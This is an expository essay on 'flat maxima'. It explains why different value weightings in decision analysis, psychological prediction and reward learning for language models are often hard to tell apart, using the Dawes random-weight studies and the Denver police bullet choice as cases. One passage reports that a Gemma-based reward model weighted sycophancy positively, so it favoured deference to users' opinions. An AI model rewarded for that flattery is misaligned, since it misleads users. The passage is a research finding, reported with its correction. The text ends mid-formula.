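# Flat maxima and the problem of telling value weightings apart

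## What a value weighting is, and when two of them count as equally good

A value weighting is a set of numbers that fixes how much each of several considerations counts when they conflict. An admissions committee that looks at test scores and grades needs one, if only implicitly, when one applicant has better scores and another has better grades. So does a company that trains a language model to be helpful and to avoid harm. The designers of such a system usually have some balance in mind, the intended weighting, and they check the system on examples. But a quite different balance, a rival weighting, may do about as well on those examples. Can ordinary evaluation distinguish the intended weighting from a rival, and if not, what other method can?

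Most formal aids to such choices follow one procedure, which McClelland (1978) set out step by step in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*. The analyst lists the attributes, the measurable things the decision maker cares about, such as cost or speed. She measures every option on every attribute and converts the measurements to a common scale of value. Then, for each option, she multiplies each value by the weight of its attribute and adds up the products. The total is the option's composite, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …, where the *x*'s are the option's values and the *w*'s are the weights, which usually sum to 1. The procedure selects the option with the highest composite.

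One of McClelland's illustrations is a commuter who wants to spend little money and little time. Give her four ways to work, with invented scores from 0 to 100, and three possible weightings (the weight on cheapness comes first):

| Option | Cheapness | Speed | Composite at 0.50 / 0.50 | Composite at 0.35 / 0.65 | Composite at 0.70 / 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 90 | 40 | 65.0 | 57.5 | 75.0 |
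| Bus | 65 | 70 | 67.5 | 68.25 | 66.5 |
| Car | 20 | 90 | 55.0 | 65.5 | 41.0 |
| Taxi | 10 | 85 | 47.5 | 58.75 | 32.5 |

She has no reason to take the taxi, whatever her weights, because it is slower than the car and costs more. The other three options form the Pareto frontier, where she can gain on one attribute only by giving something up on the other. Her weights determine which of these three is best, but a range of weights can favor the same option. The bus is best at any cheapness weight between about 0.31 and 0.54, while the bicycle is best at 0.70 and the car at 0.20.

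Suppose the commuter's true weight is 0.50, but an app that learned from her past choices has estimated it at 0.35. The app still recommends exactly what she wants every morning. Since the 1970s, decision analysts have used the term "flat maximum" for a region around the best weighting where large changes in weight barely change the score or, as in the commuter's case, do not change it at all.

An engineer checking the app would normally use an in-distribution evaluation, which tests it on fresh cases from the same source as the cases it learned from. For the commuter, that means more mornings with the same four options, and the app passes every time. An out-of-distribution test uses cases that differ in a known way from the training cases. If an express coach starts running, with 40 for cheapness and 85 for speed, the bus still wins at a weight of 0.50, by 67.5 to 62.5, but the coach wins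 at 0.35, by 69.25 to 68.25. A case like this, where the two weightings lead to different choices, is a discriminating test. It also measures the size of the error, since a commuter who follows the app loses 5 points out of 67.5 by her own weighting, or about 7%. This loss is called the regret, which is the value lost, measured by the intended weighting, when a rival weighting is used to choose. Regret is not symmetrical. If she had wanted 0.35 and the app had learned 0.50, she would have lost one point out of 69.25.

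Machine-learning researchers have met a broader form of the same problem. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. Those models may behave differently on data from elsewhere. Their simplest analogy is a system of equations with more unknowns than equations, where many solutions fit and the equations give no reason to prefer one. The models may differ in which features of the input they rely on, as well as in their weights. Which model the engineer gets can depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed, the number that starts off the procedure's random choices.

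### Four ways for two weightings to agree

"About as good" can mean at least four things. The composite scores from two weightings may correlate, so options that score high under one tend to score high under the other. The weightings may rank most pairs of options the same way. They may give the same option the highest score. Or their highest-scoring options may have nearly the same value under the intended weighting, even if the options differ.

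Stillwell and Edwards (1979), in *Rank Weighting in Multiattribute Utility Decision Making*, gave an example small enough to check by hand. A buyer compares eight cars on four attributes, with randomly generated scores. Four of the cars can be ruled out because they are dominated, meaning that some other car is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. The table shows the other four. The buyer's intended weights are 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, which Stillwell and Edwards compared with equal weights of 0.25 each. The last column uses much more uneven weights of 0.1, 0.9, 0 and 0, which are not in their paper.

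| Car | Scores on the four attributes | Intended weights | Equal weights | Lopsided weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car 2 | 37, 77, 99, 96 | 65.1 | 77.25 | 73.0 |
| Car 3 | 89, 85, 28, 63 | 78.7 | 66.25 | 85.4 |
| Car 7 | 2, 81, 29, 0 | 36.1 | 28.0 | 73.1 |
| Car 8 | 5, 91, 0, 0 | 38.4 | 24.0 | 82.4 |

Equal weights are the worse substitute for this buyer, even though their composites correlate at 0.90 with the intended ones, against 0.37 for the lopsided weights. They pick Car 2 where the buyer wants Car 3, which loses 17.3% of the attainable value, while the lopsided weights pick Car 3 and lose nothing. Counting correctly ordered pairs doesn't separate the two either, since each orders four of the six pairs as the buyer would. The loss depends on which pairs are reversed. Equal weights reverse the top two cars. The lopsided weights put Car 2 below Cars 7 and 8, which makes no difference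 to someone buying one car.

Including dominated options makes a rival weighting look even better. With all eight cars included, equal weights agree with the intended weights on 25 of 28 pairs but still pick the wrong car. Six of the 21 extra agreements are guaranteed because one car in the pair dominates the other. For example, Car 1 scores 10, 22, 24 and 42, and no sensible weighting would put it above Car 2. Removing the dominated cars also changes the correlations between attributes. Stillwell and Edwards found that all of them were positive across the full eight cars. Across the four survivors, the second attribute correlates at −0.89 with the third and −0.62 with the fourth, so shifting weight between the second attribute and either of the others tends to favour one car over another.

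McClelland argued that correlation is the wrong measure when the task is to choose one option. He proposed using the share of the attainable value that the chosen option keeps; regret is the share lost. One of his examples shows the reverse of the car example. The options lie along a quarter circle, so that *x*₁² + *x*₂² = 1, and the intended weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The best option is then (0.95, 0.32), worth 0.79. Equal weights choose (0.71, 0.71), worth 0.71, and so keep 90% of the value. Yet over the same options, the equal-weight composites account for only 12.4% of the variance in the intended ones, a correlation of about 0.35. Someone who looked only at the correlation would reject equal weights despite the small difference in value. McClelland declined to set a general threshold for an acceptable loss. He thought that keeping 95% would satisfy most people, but that even a 5% loss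 might be too much in decisions about the health and safety of many.

The accuracy of the weights is a separate measure. In *Does better weight estimation mean better decisions?*, Shkurina (2026) simulated 100,000 decisions for each of 48 set-ups, with ten options per decision and weights estimated from an imperfect expert's ranking of the attributes. With three attributes and little noise in the ranking, the estimated weights were off by 0.11 on average. Under simple weighted sums, low-noise estimates like these picked the right option about three times in four. A correction that used the true direction of every error cut the average error to under 0.04 in the three-attribute case and raised the rate of right picks to between 86% and 92%, depending on the number of attributes. More accurate weights led to better decisions in her simulation, although sizeable errors often left the pick unchanged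 and the small errors that remained after correction sometimes changed it.

### Exact and near equivalence

Two weightings may be hard to tell apart because there is too little evidence, or because that kind of evidence could never separate them. The simplest example of the second case is a difference in scale. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 rank every possible set of options the same way as weights of 5 and 5, so no record of choices, however long, can distinguish them, and no one needs to tell them apart.

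*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) makes the idea precise for reward functions, which assign a number to each step an agent takes and so play the role of a composite in tasks with many steps. The paper models a source of data as a function *f* that turns the true reward function into something a learner can observe, such as an expert's behaviour or her preferences between whole courses of action. Two reward functions *R*₁ and *R*₂ are exactly equivalent for that source if *f*(*R*₁) = *f*(*R*₂). Even infinite data from that source could not distinguish them, because both produce the same data.

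The ambiguity is harmless if any two reward functions with the same *f* also have the same *g*, where *g* is whatever the user wants from the reward function. For example, *g* might be the best policy, meaning the best rule for acting, in a certain environment. Rescaling the rewards doesn't change the best policy, and neither does a less obvious change that researchers call potential shaping. The designer assigns a number to every state, then at each step adds the new state's number (discounted for delay) to the agent's reward and subtracts the old state's number. The step-by-step rewards can look entirely different as a result.

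Whether two weightings are exactly equivalent therefore depends on the source of data. If the app only ever records which of four fixed options the commuter takes, cheapness weights of 0.35 and 0.50 are exactly equivalent. If the coach runs one morning in a hundred, they are only nearly equivalent. The difference probably won't show up in a few weeks of records, but it will in several years of clean ones.

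Both situations arise when researchers estimate weights for language models. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Anthropic's published constitution for its model Claude, a long statement of how the model should behave, into 329 separately scored items. They wanted to estimate the items' weights from rankings of candidate responses, but many of the behaviours rarely or never arose in their experiments. An item on which all the candidates score the same cancels out of every comparison, so any weight fits the rankings, and when an item's scores vary only occasionally, the rankings determine its weight only loosely. They worked with 89 of the items, mainly those that varied enough to be informative.

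Small samples also make weightings hard to tell apart. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) said regression needs 15 or 20 observations per predictor before its fitted weights predict new cases better than equal weights. More data of the same kind will fix this. If two weightings are exactly equivalent for a source and the difference between them matters, only another source can tell them apart.

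### Weights inside a system and weights that summarise it

In some systems, the weighting is an explicit component. Many developers train language models using scores from a reward model, which is itself trained on human comparisons to score outputs. Some now write out the scoring criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the general form of such a reward as a weighted sum of the scores on each criterion. The reward in *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026) is the plain average of the scores on five criteria, so each has a weight of one fifth. An earlier system, ArmoRM, learns to weight 19 attributes differently depending on the user's prompt.

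An explicit weight can be inspected. When Gaebler and colleagues fitted weights to rankings made by Google's Gemma model, which had been given the constitution, the weight on sycophancy came out positive (it was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS). The Gemma-based reward therefore gave higher scores to deference to the user's opinions, which the constitution discourages. They could correct this by changing the weight, and the models they then trained became less sensitive to what users said they liked. But the explicit weights were part of the reward, and the trained language models had billions of parameters, none of which anyone could identify as the weight on sycophancy.

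For a network like that, as for a person, a weighting may only summarise behaviour. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, proposed fitting weighted sums to clinicians' judgments of patients as a way to describe how they judge. He called this kind of description "paramorphic". As Dawes explained it, a weighted average can simulate what the judges do even though they don't compute one in their heads.

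A set of fitted weights can predict a judge's ratings well and still mislead about how the judge reached them. Hoffman gave an example with two pieces of information, A and B. The judge's ratings correlate at 0.40 with A and at zero with B, while A and B correlate at 0.707 with each other. The best-fitting weights are 0.80 for A and −0.566 for B. Hoffman pointed out that B would get the same negative weight even if the judge had never had access to it. He proposed multiplying each fitted weight by the correlation between that piece of information and the ratings, then dividing by the share of variance that the whole model explains. This gives A a relative weight of 1 and B a weight of 0.

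*Utility Engineering* (2025) takes a similar approach to language models. It fits utilities, numbers for how strongly a model favours each outcome, to the model's choices, and the fit is good. It then trains linear probes, which are simple predictors, on the model's internal activations. The probes can predict the fitted utilities, and they do so more accurately in larger models. The activations therefore carry information about what the model will favour. This doesn't show that the model uses that information to choose, because a probe can succeed on anything that correlates with the utilities.

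*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds difficulties both with identifying goals from behaviour and with using probes to identify them. An account based on behaviour depends on how the researcher defines a goal and an agent. A probe has to generalise from examples of goal-seeking, without an exact criterion for what counts. In the paper's example, a mouse in a grid learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. As long as cheese is the only yellow thing in the grid, "searching for cheese" and "searching for something yellow" both fit everything the mouse does.

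## Predicting grades and diagnoses with almost arbitrary weights

Psychologists were comparing rival weightings decades before anyone fitted them to language models, and they often had an outcome to check the weights against, such as whether a patient turned out to be psychotic or how a student did at university. An analyst can use these outcomes to find the weights that would have predicted them best, and to measure how much worse any other set does. In this section, those best weights take the place of the intended weighting. The usual measure of success is validity, the correlation between the composite and the outcome.

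Wilks (1938) gave an early general result in *Weighting systems for linear functions of correlated variables*. Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, summarised it as showing that almost any weighting of attributes yields the same predictions if there are enough attributes and they correlate positively with one another. Wainer quotes the psychologist Bert Green as saying that test makers had simply been adding up item scores since the Army Alpha, the intelligence test that the US Army gave recruits in the First World War. Decision researchers kept finding the same thing. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973) wrote in *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research* that flat maxima had been "rediscovered, with dismay, perhaps a dozen times".

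### Ten thousand sets of random weights

The best-known rediscovery began with the puzzling finding that weights fitted to an expert judge's predictions usually predict better than the judge does. Fitted weights beat all 80 judges in a study at the University of Illinois, 40 of 41 at the University of Oregon, and 26 of 29 in a study of clinical psychologists. Robyn Dawes had suggested in 1971 that the weights preserve the judge's valid principles and leave out the effects of fatigue, headaches and boredom.

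Dawes (1972) reported in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* that he had been wrong. He had asked a research assistant to try weights that were not based on expert judgment. For each attribute, the assistant drew a random number from a normal distribution and used its absolute value as the weight. The attributes were already scored so that higher values were associated with more of the outcome, so every random weight had the right sign. The assistant built 10,000 such models for each data set.

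The neurosis data came from psychiatric patients (roughly 1,200 in the 1972 account, 861 in the 1979 one) who had taken a personality questionnaire that yields eleven scores. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists, some of them still students, used the scores to judge whether each patient was neurotic or psychotic. The outcome to be predicted was a later diagnosis based on fuller information. At Illinois, 80 students predicted the first-year grades of 90 graduate students in psychology from ten scores, including aptitude tests, college grades and peer ratings of extroversion. Forty-one students at Oregon made the same predictions.

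The fourth data set compared the Oregon psychology department's admissions ratings with the ratings that faculty gave the same students two to five years into the programme. Its three attributes were a Graduate Record Examination (GRE) score, undergraduate grades, and a rough rating of the undergraduate college. The fifth came from a laboratory task by Yntema and Torgerson in which people learned to estimate the value of ellipses. The value was calculated from size, eccentricity and greyness with the formula *ij* + *jk* + *ik*, which is not a weighted sum.

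| Data set | Judges | Weights fitted to judges | Random weights (average) | Equal weights | Regression, tried on new cases | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
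| Value of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The last column, from the version of the table Dawes published in 1979, gives the validity of the weights that best fit the same cases. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan had brought the results to a wide readership in *Psychological Bulletin* in 1974.

Random weights did better than weights fitted to the judges in three rows and slightly worse in the other two. Equal weights did better in all five. Both sets of grade predictions concern the same 90 students, so the table is a little less broad than it looks. Still, the result undermined Dawes's earlier explanation. If random weights with the right signs predict about as well as an expert's fitted weights, the success of the fitted weights is no evidence that they have captured the expert's judgment. Dawes himself concluded that weighted sums are useful for making decisions but are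 "lousy models of human judgment", because almost any data will fit them.

Over thousands of draws, the random weights average out to equal weights. The average of several positively valid composites predicts at least as well as the composites do on average, so equal weights had to do at least as well as the typical random weights. The size of the gap is also predictable. A composite with random positive weights correlates with the equal-weight composite at 0.87 on average when there are three uncorrelated attributes, and at 0.82 when there are ten or eleven. Multiplying the equal-weight validities by these correlations gives expected averages of 0.84 for the ellipses, 0.49 for the grades, 0.42 for the faculty ratings and 0.28 for the diagnoses. Dawes's 10,000 random models averaged 0.84, 0.51, 0.39 and 0.30, respectively.

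### The correlation between two composites

The agreement between two weightings can be calculated before anyone collects an outcome. Suppose each attribute has been standardised, so that it has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that two attributes correlate at *r*. One weighting gives them weights *a*₁ and *a*₂, the other *b*₁ and *b*₂. The correlation between the two composites is

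ρ = [*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + *r*(*a*₁*b*₂ + *a*₂*b*₁)] / √[(*a*₁² + *a*₂² + 2*r a*₁*a*₂)(*b*₁² + *b*₂² + 2*r b*₁*b*₂)].

The numerator is the covariance of the composites, and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations. Suppose one weighting gives two uncorrelated attributes weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and another gives them equal weights of 0.5. The numerator is 0.375 + 0.125 = 0.5, and the two variances are 0.625 and 0.5, so ρ = 0.5 / √0.3125 = 0.89. The correlation is this high even though the first weighting counts one attribute three times as heavily as the other. If the attributes correlate at 0.5, ρ rises to 0.96.

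Adding attributes brings the scores from two weightings closer together only if the attributes are correlated. Suppose half the attributes should have three times the weight of the other half, and an analyst weights them all equally. If the attributes are uncorrelated, the correlation ρ between the correct scores and the analyst's is 0.89 whether there are two attributes or fifty. If every pair of attributes correlates at 0.3, ρ is about 0.98 with ten attributes and 0.99 with fifty. Any positive weighting picks up what the attributes share, and this shared part adds up as their number grows, while their separate parts largely cancel. This explains the result Wilks proved.

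Comparing two sets of weights directly can give a misleading idea of how closely their composites agree. John and Edwards (1978), in *Importance Weight Assessment for Additive, Riskless Preference Functions*, pointed out that weights of 0.9999 and 0.0001 correlate perfectly with weights of 0.5001 and 0.4999, since both sets put the first attribute higher, but that the composites correlate at only 0.71 when the attributes are uncorrelated. In another of their examples, the true weights are 0.40, 0.22, 0.20 and 0.18. A rule that converts ranks to weights gives 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which matches the largest true weight, and its composites correlate at 0.978 with the true ones. A rule that gives 0.48, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.12 overstates the largest weight, yet its composites correlate slightly more closely with the true ones, at 0.983. Equal weights reach 0.944.

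The correlation between composites also fixes how well a rival will predict. Write the outcome as the best composite plus an error. The error cannot correlate with any attribute, because if it did, a change in the weights would shrink it. A rival composite is made of the same attributes, so it can correlate with the outcome only through the best composite. Hence

validity of the rival = validity of the best weights × ρ.

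For the faculty ratings, equal weights had a validity of 0.48 and the best weights 0.54, so the two composites must have correlated at 0.48 / 0.54, or 0.89. An admissions committee that used equal weights would lose about as much as someone who weights two uncorrelated attributes equally when the right ratio is three to one, where the correlation is also 0.89.

### Why the score is flat

A case with one adjustable number shows where flatness comes from. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards considered a person who sees two lights and must say which is brighter. On each trial she estimates the probability that the first is brighter, and she answers "first" if her estimate is above a cutoff. A right answer pays one cent and a wrong one nothing. If her estimates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best cutoff is 1/2, which earns 0.75 cents a trial on average. A cutoff of 1/4, half the best value, still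 earns 0.6875 cents, about 8% less.

The low cutoff changes her answer only when the probability lies between 1/4 and 1/2, which happens on a quarter of the trials. Each of these mistakes costs between half a cent (at 1/4) and nothing (at 1/2), or a quarter of a cent on average, so her average loss over all trials is a sixteenth of a cent per trial. If she halves the error in her cutoff, she makes half as many mistakes and each costs half as much on average, so the loss falls to a quarter of what it was. Multiplying all the payoffs by the same number leaves the loss at the same percentage of what she could earn.

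Errors in weights behave in the same way. If each composite is drawn as an arrow, the correlation between two composites is ρ = cos θ, where θ is the angle between their arrows. The loss in validity, as a share of the best validity, is 1 − cos θ. For small angles this is close to θ²/2, with θ in radians, so the loss grows roughly with the square of the angle.

The share of applicant pairs that two weightings order differently grows in proportion to the angle θ between them. For two applicants picked at random, subtracting the second one's attributes from the first one's gives a pair of differences. If the attributes are uncorrelated and normally distributed, these differences are equally likely to point in any direction. Under each weighting, the first applicant scores higher when the differences fall on one side of a line through the origin, and the second scores higher when they fall on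 the other. The lines for the two weightings cross at the angle θ, and the order of the applicants changes when the differences fall in either of two opposite wedges between the lines. Together the wedges take up 2θ of the full circle of 2π, so the share of pairs ordered differently is θ/π. The same formula holds for correlated attributes if θ is calculated from the correlation between the composites.

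The table compares various weights on two uncorrelated, normally distributed attributes with equal weights, on the assumption that equal weights are right.

| Rival weights | θ | ρ | Loss in validity | Pairs ordered differently | Average gap in those pairs, relative to all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 / 0.45 | 5.7° | 0.995 | 0.5% | 3% | 8% |
| 0.60 / 0.40 | 11.3° | 0.981 | 1.9% | 6% | 15% |
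| 0.75 / 0.25 | 26.6° | 0.894 | 10.6% | 15% | 36% |
| 1 / 0 | 45° | 0.707 | 29.3% | 25% | 59% |

At 0.75 and 0.25, the rival reverses the order of about one pair in seven but loses only a tenth of the validity, because the reversed pairs are mostly close calls. They lie near the line where the two applicants are tied. The last column gives the average gap between the applicants in these pairs, measured by the right weights. As the angle shrinks, there are fewer reversed pairs and the gaps in them get smaller.

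If the attributes are normally distributed, a committee that picks the top applicant by a rival weighting keeps, on average, a fraction ρ of the advantage that the right weights would have had over a random pick. Its regret is therefore 1 − cos θ of that advantage, whatever the number of applicants. A validity score measures this small average loss, but an applicant who is accepted under one weighting and rejected under the other may care more about the 15% of pairs that the two weightings rank differently.

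### Where the flatness gives out

Dawes's own table includes a case where equal weights did poorly. On the neurosis data, equal-weight predictions correlated at 0.34 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.46 for the best weights, so they accounted for about 12% of the variance instead of 21%. The two composites correlated with each other at 0.74, which is nearly as low as if one had ignored one of two uncorrelated attributes that deserve the same weight.

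Small samples favour equal weights because fitted weights suffer from sampling error, a separate effect from flatness. For the 90 Illinois students, the best weights reached a validity of 0.69, equal weights 0.60, and regression weights only 0.57 on new cases. With ten attributes, there were nine students per weight, fewer than the 15 or 20 that Dawes thought necessary. Wainer pointed out that fitted weights absorb some of the noise in the sample and that a few unusual cases can change them a lot. Equal weights avoid both problems because no one estimates them from the data. Flatness therefore explains why equal weights lost only 0.09 on the grades, and sampling error explains why regression lost more. On the neurosis data, with hundreds of patients, regression kept its validity of 0.46 on new cases, and equal weights had no such advantage.

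Einhorn and Hogarth (1975) had recommended dropping equal weights once a large sample could show that the true weights differed, and the neurosis data favour their view. Wainer disagreed and thought equal weights would do well even against perfectly known ones. His theorem supposes that *k* uncorrelated attributes have true weights spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75, and that the analyst gives each a weight of 0.5. He wrote that the expected loss is less than *k*/96 of the outcome's variance, but his integral leaves out the density of the uniform distribution. The correct figure is *k*/48, or about 4% of the variance for two attributes. The theorem's condition is also hard to meet. Two uncorrelated attributes with true weights of 0.75 would together explain 112.5% of the variance, which is impossible, so the weights cannot range freely over that interval. The theorem also leaves out attributes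 that deserve almost no weight, which are the ones equal weights overrate.

All these results assume that the signs of the weights are right, and the signs carry a great deal of information. Eleven attributes allow 2,048 combinations of signs, and Dawes's random weights always used the right one. Had he drawn the signs at random as well, the average validity would have been about zero. Even one wrong sign can make a large difference. If the right weights are 0.75 and 0.25, using 0.5 and −0.5 instead of 0.5 and 0.5 lowers the correlation between the composites from 0.89 to 0.45, again with uncorrelated attributes.

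Equal weights also mean little until the attributes are on a common scale. Suppose GRE scores have a standard deviation of 100 points and grades have one of 0.4 points. A committee that adds the raw numbers in effect gives the GRE 250 times the weight of grades. If the two are uncorrelated, and on a common scale grades should have a weight of 0.75 and the GRE 0.25, the committee's totals would have a correlation of only about 0.32 with the correctly weighted ones.

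Some attributes have no obvious sign. John and Edwards report that Keren and Newman (1978) objected to equal weighting because of suppressor variables. These improve a prediction by cancelling an irrelevant part of another attribute, and may not correlate with the outcome at all. Hoffman's example of the judge with two pieces of information, A and B, has this structure. The best weights, with B negative, give a validity of 0.57, while equal positive weights give 0.22. Wainer told analysts to look into any negative weight that persisted, which would reveal the problem, but his first step was to discard attributes of uncertain direction. Discarding B leaves a validity of 0.40.

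### Fungible weights

Niels Waller proved in *Fungible weights in multiple regression* (2008) that with three or more attributes, any set of weights other than the best belongs to an infinite class whose members all fit the data equally well. He called these weights fungible, meaning interchangeable. The result requires at least three attributes because only two directions lie at a given angle from the best one when there are two attributes, whereas with three they form a cone.

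Weights in the same class can differ greatly. A guide to the method, UCLA's *How can I generate fungible regression weights*, uses a drop of 0.005 in *R*², the share of variance explained. Suppose three attributes correlate with one another at 0.9, equal weights are best, and those weights have a validity of 0.54, the same as the best weights for the faculty ratings. Equal weights then explain 29.2% of the variance. Weights in the proportions 1.86, 1 and 0.14 explain 28.7%, and so do weights of 0.14, 1 and 1.86. The first set gives the first attribute thirteen times the weight of the third, and the second set reverses this. More data would not narrow this range, because it depends on the correlations between the attributes and the drop in fit the analyst will accept. In *Locating the extrema of fungible regression weights*, Waller and Jones gave methods for finding the weights in a class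 that are most and least like the best weights, so that an analyst can see how far the weights could move at that level of fit.

Researchers have disagreed about whether this is a problem. Lovie and Lovie (1986), in *The Flat Maximum Effect and Linear Scoring Models for Prediction*, argued against the view that flat maxima put a "curse of insensitivity" on the study of judgment. If several models predict about equally well, a bank or clinic can choose the one that is cheapest to build and easiest to use. The paper's examples are scoring systems for credit and for the risk of sudden infant death.

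Later work on prediction mostly supports them. *Accuracy gains from conservative forecasting*, which tested election models, cites a review that found equal weights often forecast better than regression weights. The paper recommends moving fitted weights part of the way towards equality, and further the less certain the forecaster is about them. *A greedy regression algorithm with coarse weights offers novel advantages* describes a method that allows only weights of +1 and −1 for the attributes it keeps. By some measures, this method predicts better than methods that fit exact numbers.

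Even deliberately bad weights may do less harm than one would expect. *Multivariable risk prediction can greatly enhance the statistical power* concerns scores that sort patients in a clinical trial by risk, to show whether a treatment works better for some than for others. With the right weights, the trial had an 82% chance of detecting a real difference. Swapping the weights of the strong and weak risk factors reduced that to 69%, still far better than the 37% from using one strong factor alone. Dawes had similarly concluded in 1972 that the important problem was finding the right variables and that weighting them was secondary.

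Flatness is a problem for anyone who needs the weights themselves, whether to learn what a judge values or to check what a system will do in other settings. *Interrogating the validity of cumulative indices of environmental and genetic risk* suggests that the problem of fungible weights largely disappears if equal weighting is justified, since that leaves fewer weights to estimate. But a good fit doesn't justify equal weighting when many sets of unequal weights fit almost as well.

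The choice of weights can matter a great deal when the population changes. If the three attributes in the earlier example are normally distributed and correlate at 0.9, the two opposite weightings disagree on about 8% of pairs. If the attributes are uncorrelated, the same weightings disagree on 39%. Negative correlations can raise this figure further, which is why the weights mattered so much when Denver had to choose ammunition for its police.

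## Choosing police ammunition, where the weights decide the outcome

In 1974 the Denver Police Department decided to change its handgun ammunition, on the grounds that the standard round-nosed bullet too often left the person it hit able to shoot back. The police chief recommended a hollow-point bullet, which he said flattened on impact and so would stop people more reliably, penetrate less and ricochet less. Critics, including the American Civil Liberties Union and minority groups, replied that hollow points were the outlawed "dum-dum" bullets and caused worse injuries. A bill, *Ordinance to Prohibit the use of hollow-pointed ammunition by Denver Police* (1974), would have banned them. Both sides brought in ballistics experts and argued over particular bullets without first settling what a police bullet ought to do.

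Two psychologists, Hammond and Adelman, divided the problem between policy makers, who decided what mattered in a bullet, and ballistics experts, who rated how 80 bullets performed (*Science, Values, and Human Judgment*, 1976). The policy makers cared about stopping effectiveness, the risk of serious injury and the danger to bystanders. Hammond and Adelman gave these attributes equal weight and found a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the standard one and was less likely to injure them or threaten bystanders. The police and the city council both accepted it.

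Dawes, in his 1979 paper on improper linear models, counted this as a practical success for equal weights, and they did help settle a bitter public argument. But the new bullet was better than the old one on every attribute, so any positive weights would have favoured the change. This comparison is therefore no evidence that equal weights were right, or even nearly right. The weights mattered only in the choice between the new bullet and the other good ones.

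McClelland went back to the ratings to examine that choice, using two attributes. One was stopping effectiveness, the probability that a man shot in the torso could not return fire. The other was the probability that he would die within two weeks, reversed so that a higher score meant less injury. The two correlated at −0.98. Only three of the 80 bullets could have the highest weighted sum, whatever the weights. Their scores for stopping effectiveness and low injury, each scaled from 0 to 1, were (0, 1), (0.28, 0.86) and (1, 0). The low-injury bullet wins if the weight on stopping effectiveness is below 0.33, the compromise bullet if it is between 0.33 and 0.54, and the high-stopping bullet if it is above 0.54.

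| Right weight on stopping effectiveness | Low-injury bullet | Compromise bullet | High-stopping bullet | Value kept by choosing with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 93% |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 85% |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 65% |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.90 | 38% |

With equal weights, the compromise bullet always scores highest. It is the best choice for a city whose right weight is 0.4 and a tolerable one at 0.2. At 0.55 it is no longer the best choice, but the city loses less than 2% of the attainable value by using it. At 0.7 the city loses over a third.

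The percentages depend on where the scales start. If every bullet scored one point more, the compromise bullet would keep 86% of the best bullet's value at a weight of 0.7 instead of 65%, although the gap between the two would still be 0.25 points. McClelland's measure is easiest to interpret when a score of zero has a meaning, such as no value at all. Another way to express the loss is to compare all three bullets. At a weight of 0.7, the compromise bullet's value is less than two fifths of the way from the worst bullet's to the best bullet's.

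The result of equal weighting also depends on how the analyst lists the attributes. The experts' ratings of injury and of danger to bystanders were almost indistinguishable. An analyst who weighted the three attributes equally would therefore in effect have put 1/3 on stopping effectiveness and 2/3 on avoiding harm, almost exactly the weights at which the choice switches to the low-injury bullet. If the analyst had merged the two kinds of harm into one attribute, equal weighting would have put 1/2 on stopping effectiveness and 1/2 on avoiding harm, and led to the compromise.

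### From predicting to choosing

McClelland thought the Denver case was typical of decisions, and that the theorems in favour of equal weights came from a different kind of problem. Someone fitting a regression wants accurate predictions for every case, including the obviously good and bad ones, while someone making a decision wants to find the best option or the best few.

In graduate admissions, for example, test scores and grades correlate positively among applicants, so almost any positive weights produce similar rankings. But a committee doesn't need weights to prefer an applicant with a score of 700 and a grade average of 3.8 to one with 400 and 2.5. The hard cases are applicants with high scores and low grades, or the reverse. McClelland called the positive correlation "only apparent" because it disappears among these applicants.

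The next step is to remove the dominated options. With two attributes, any switch between the remaining options gains on one attribute and loses on the other, so their rankings on the two attributes are exact opposites, with a rank correlation of −1. The ordinary correlation also depends on how the options are spaced, and can lie anywhere between 0 and −1. Attributes often conflict even before this step, as they did in Denver, because getting more of one good thing usually means giving up some of another.

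To see which correlations are likely in practice, McClelland modelled the frontier with the curves *x*₁ᵃ + *x*₂ᵃ = 1. When *a* is 1, the frontier is a straight line, and gaining a point on one attribute means losing a point on the other. As *a* rises, the curve bulges outwards and good compromises appear. At *a* = 8, one option scores 0.92 on both attributes, so there is little left to decide. If *a* is below 1, the curve bends inwards and a weighted sum always selects one of the two ends. He simulated 5,000 options along each curve and found correlations of −0.93 at *a* = 2, −0.86 at *a* = 3 and −0.73 at *a* = 8. Among eight non-dominated cars from another study, the correlation between quality and low cost was −0.87.

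Negative correlations have a drastic effect on the agreement between composites. Suppose the right weights are 0.75 and 0.25 and the analyst uses 0.5 and 0.5. With these weights, the formula for the correlation between two composites gives a squared correlation of

ρ² = 0.5(1 + *r*) / (0.625 + 0.375*r*).

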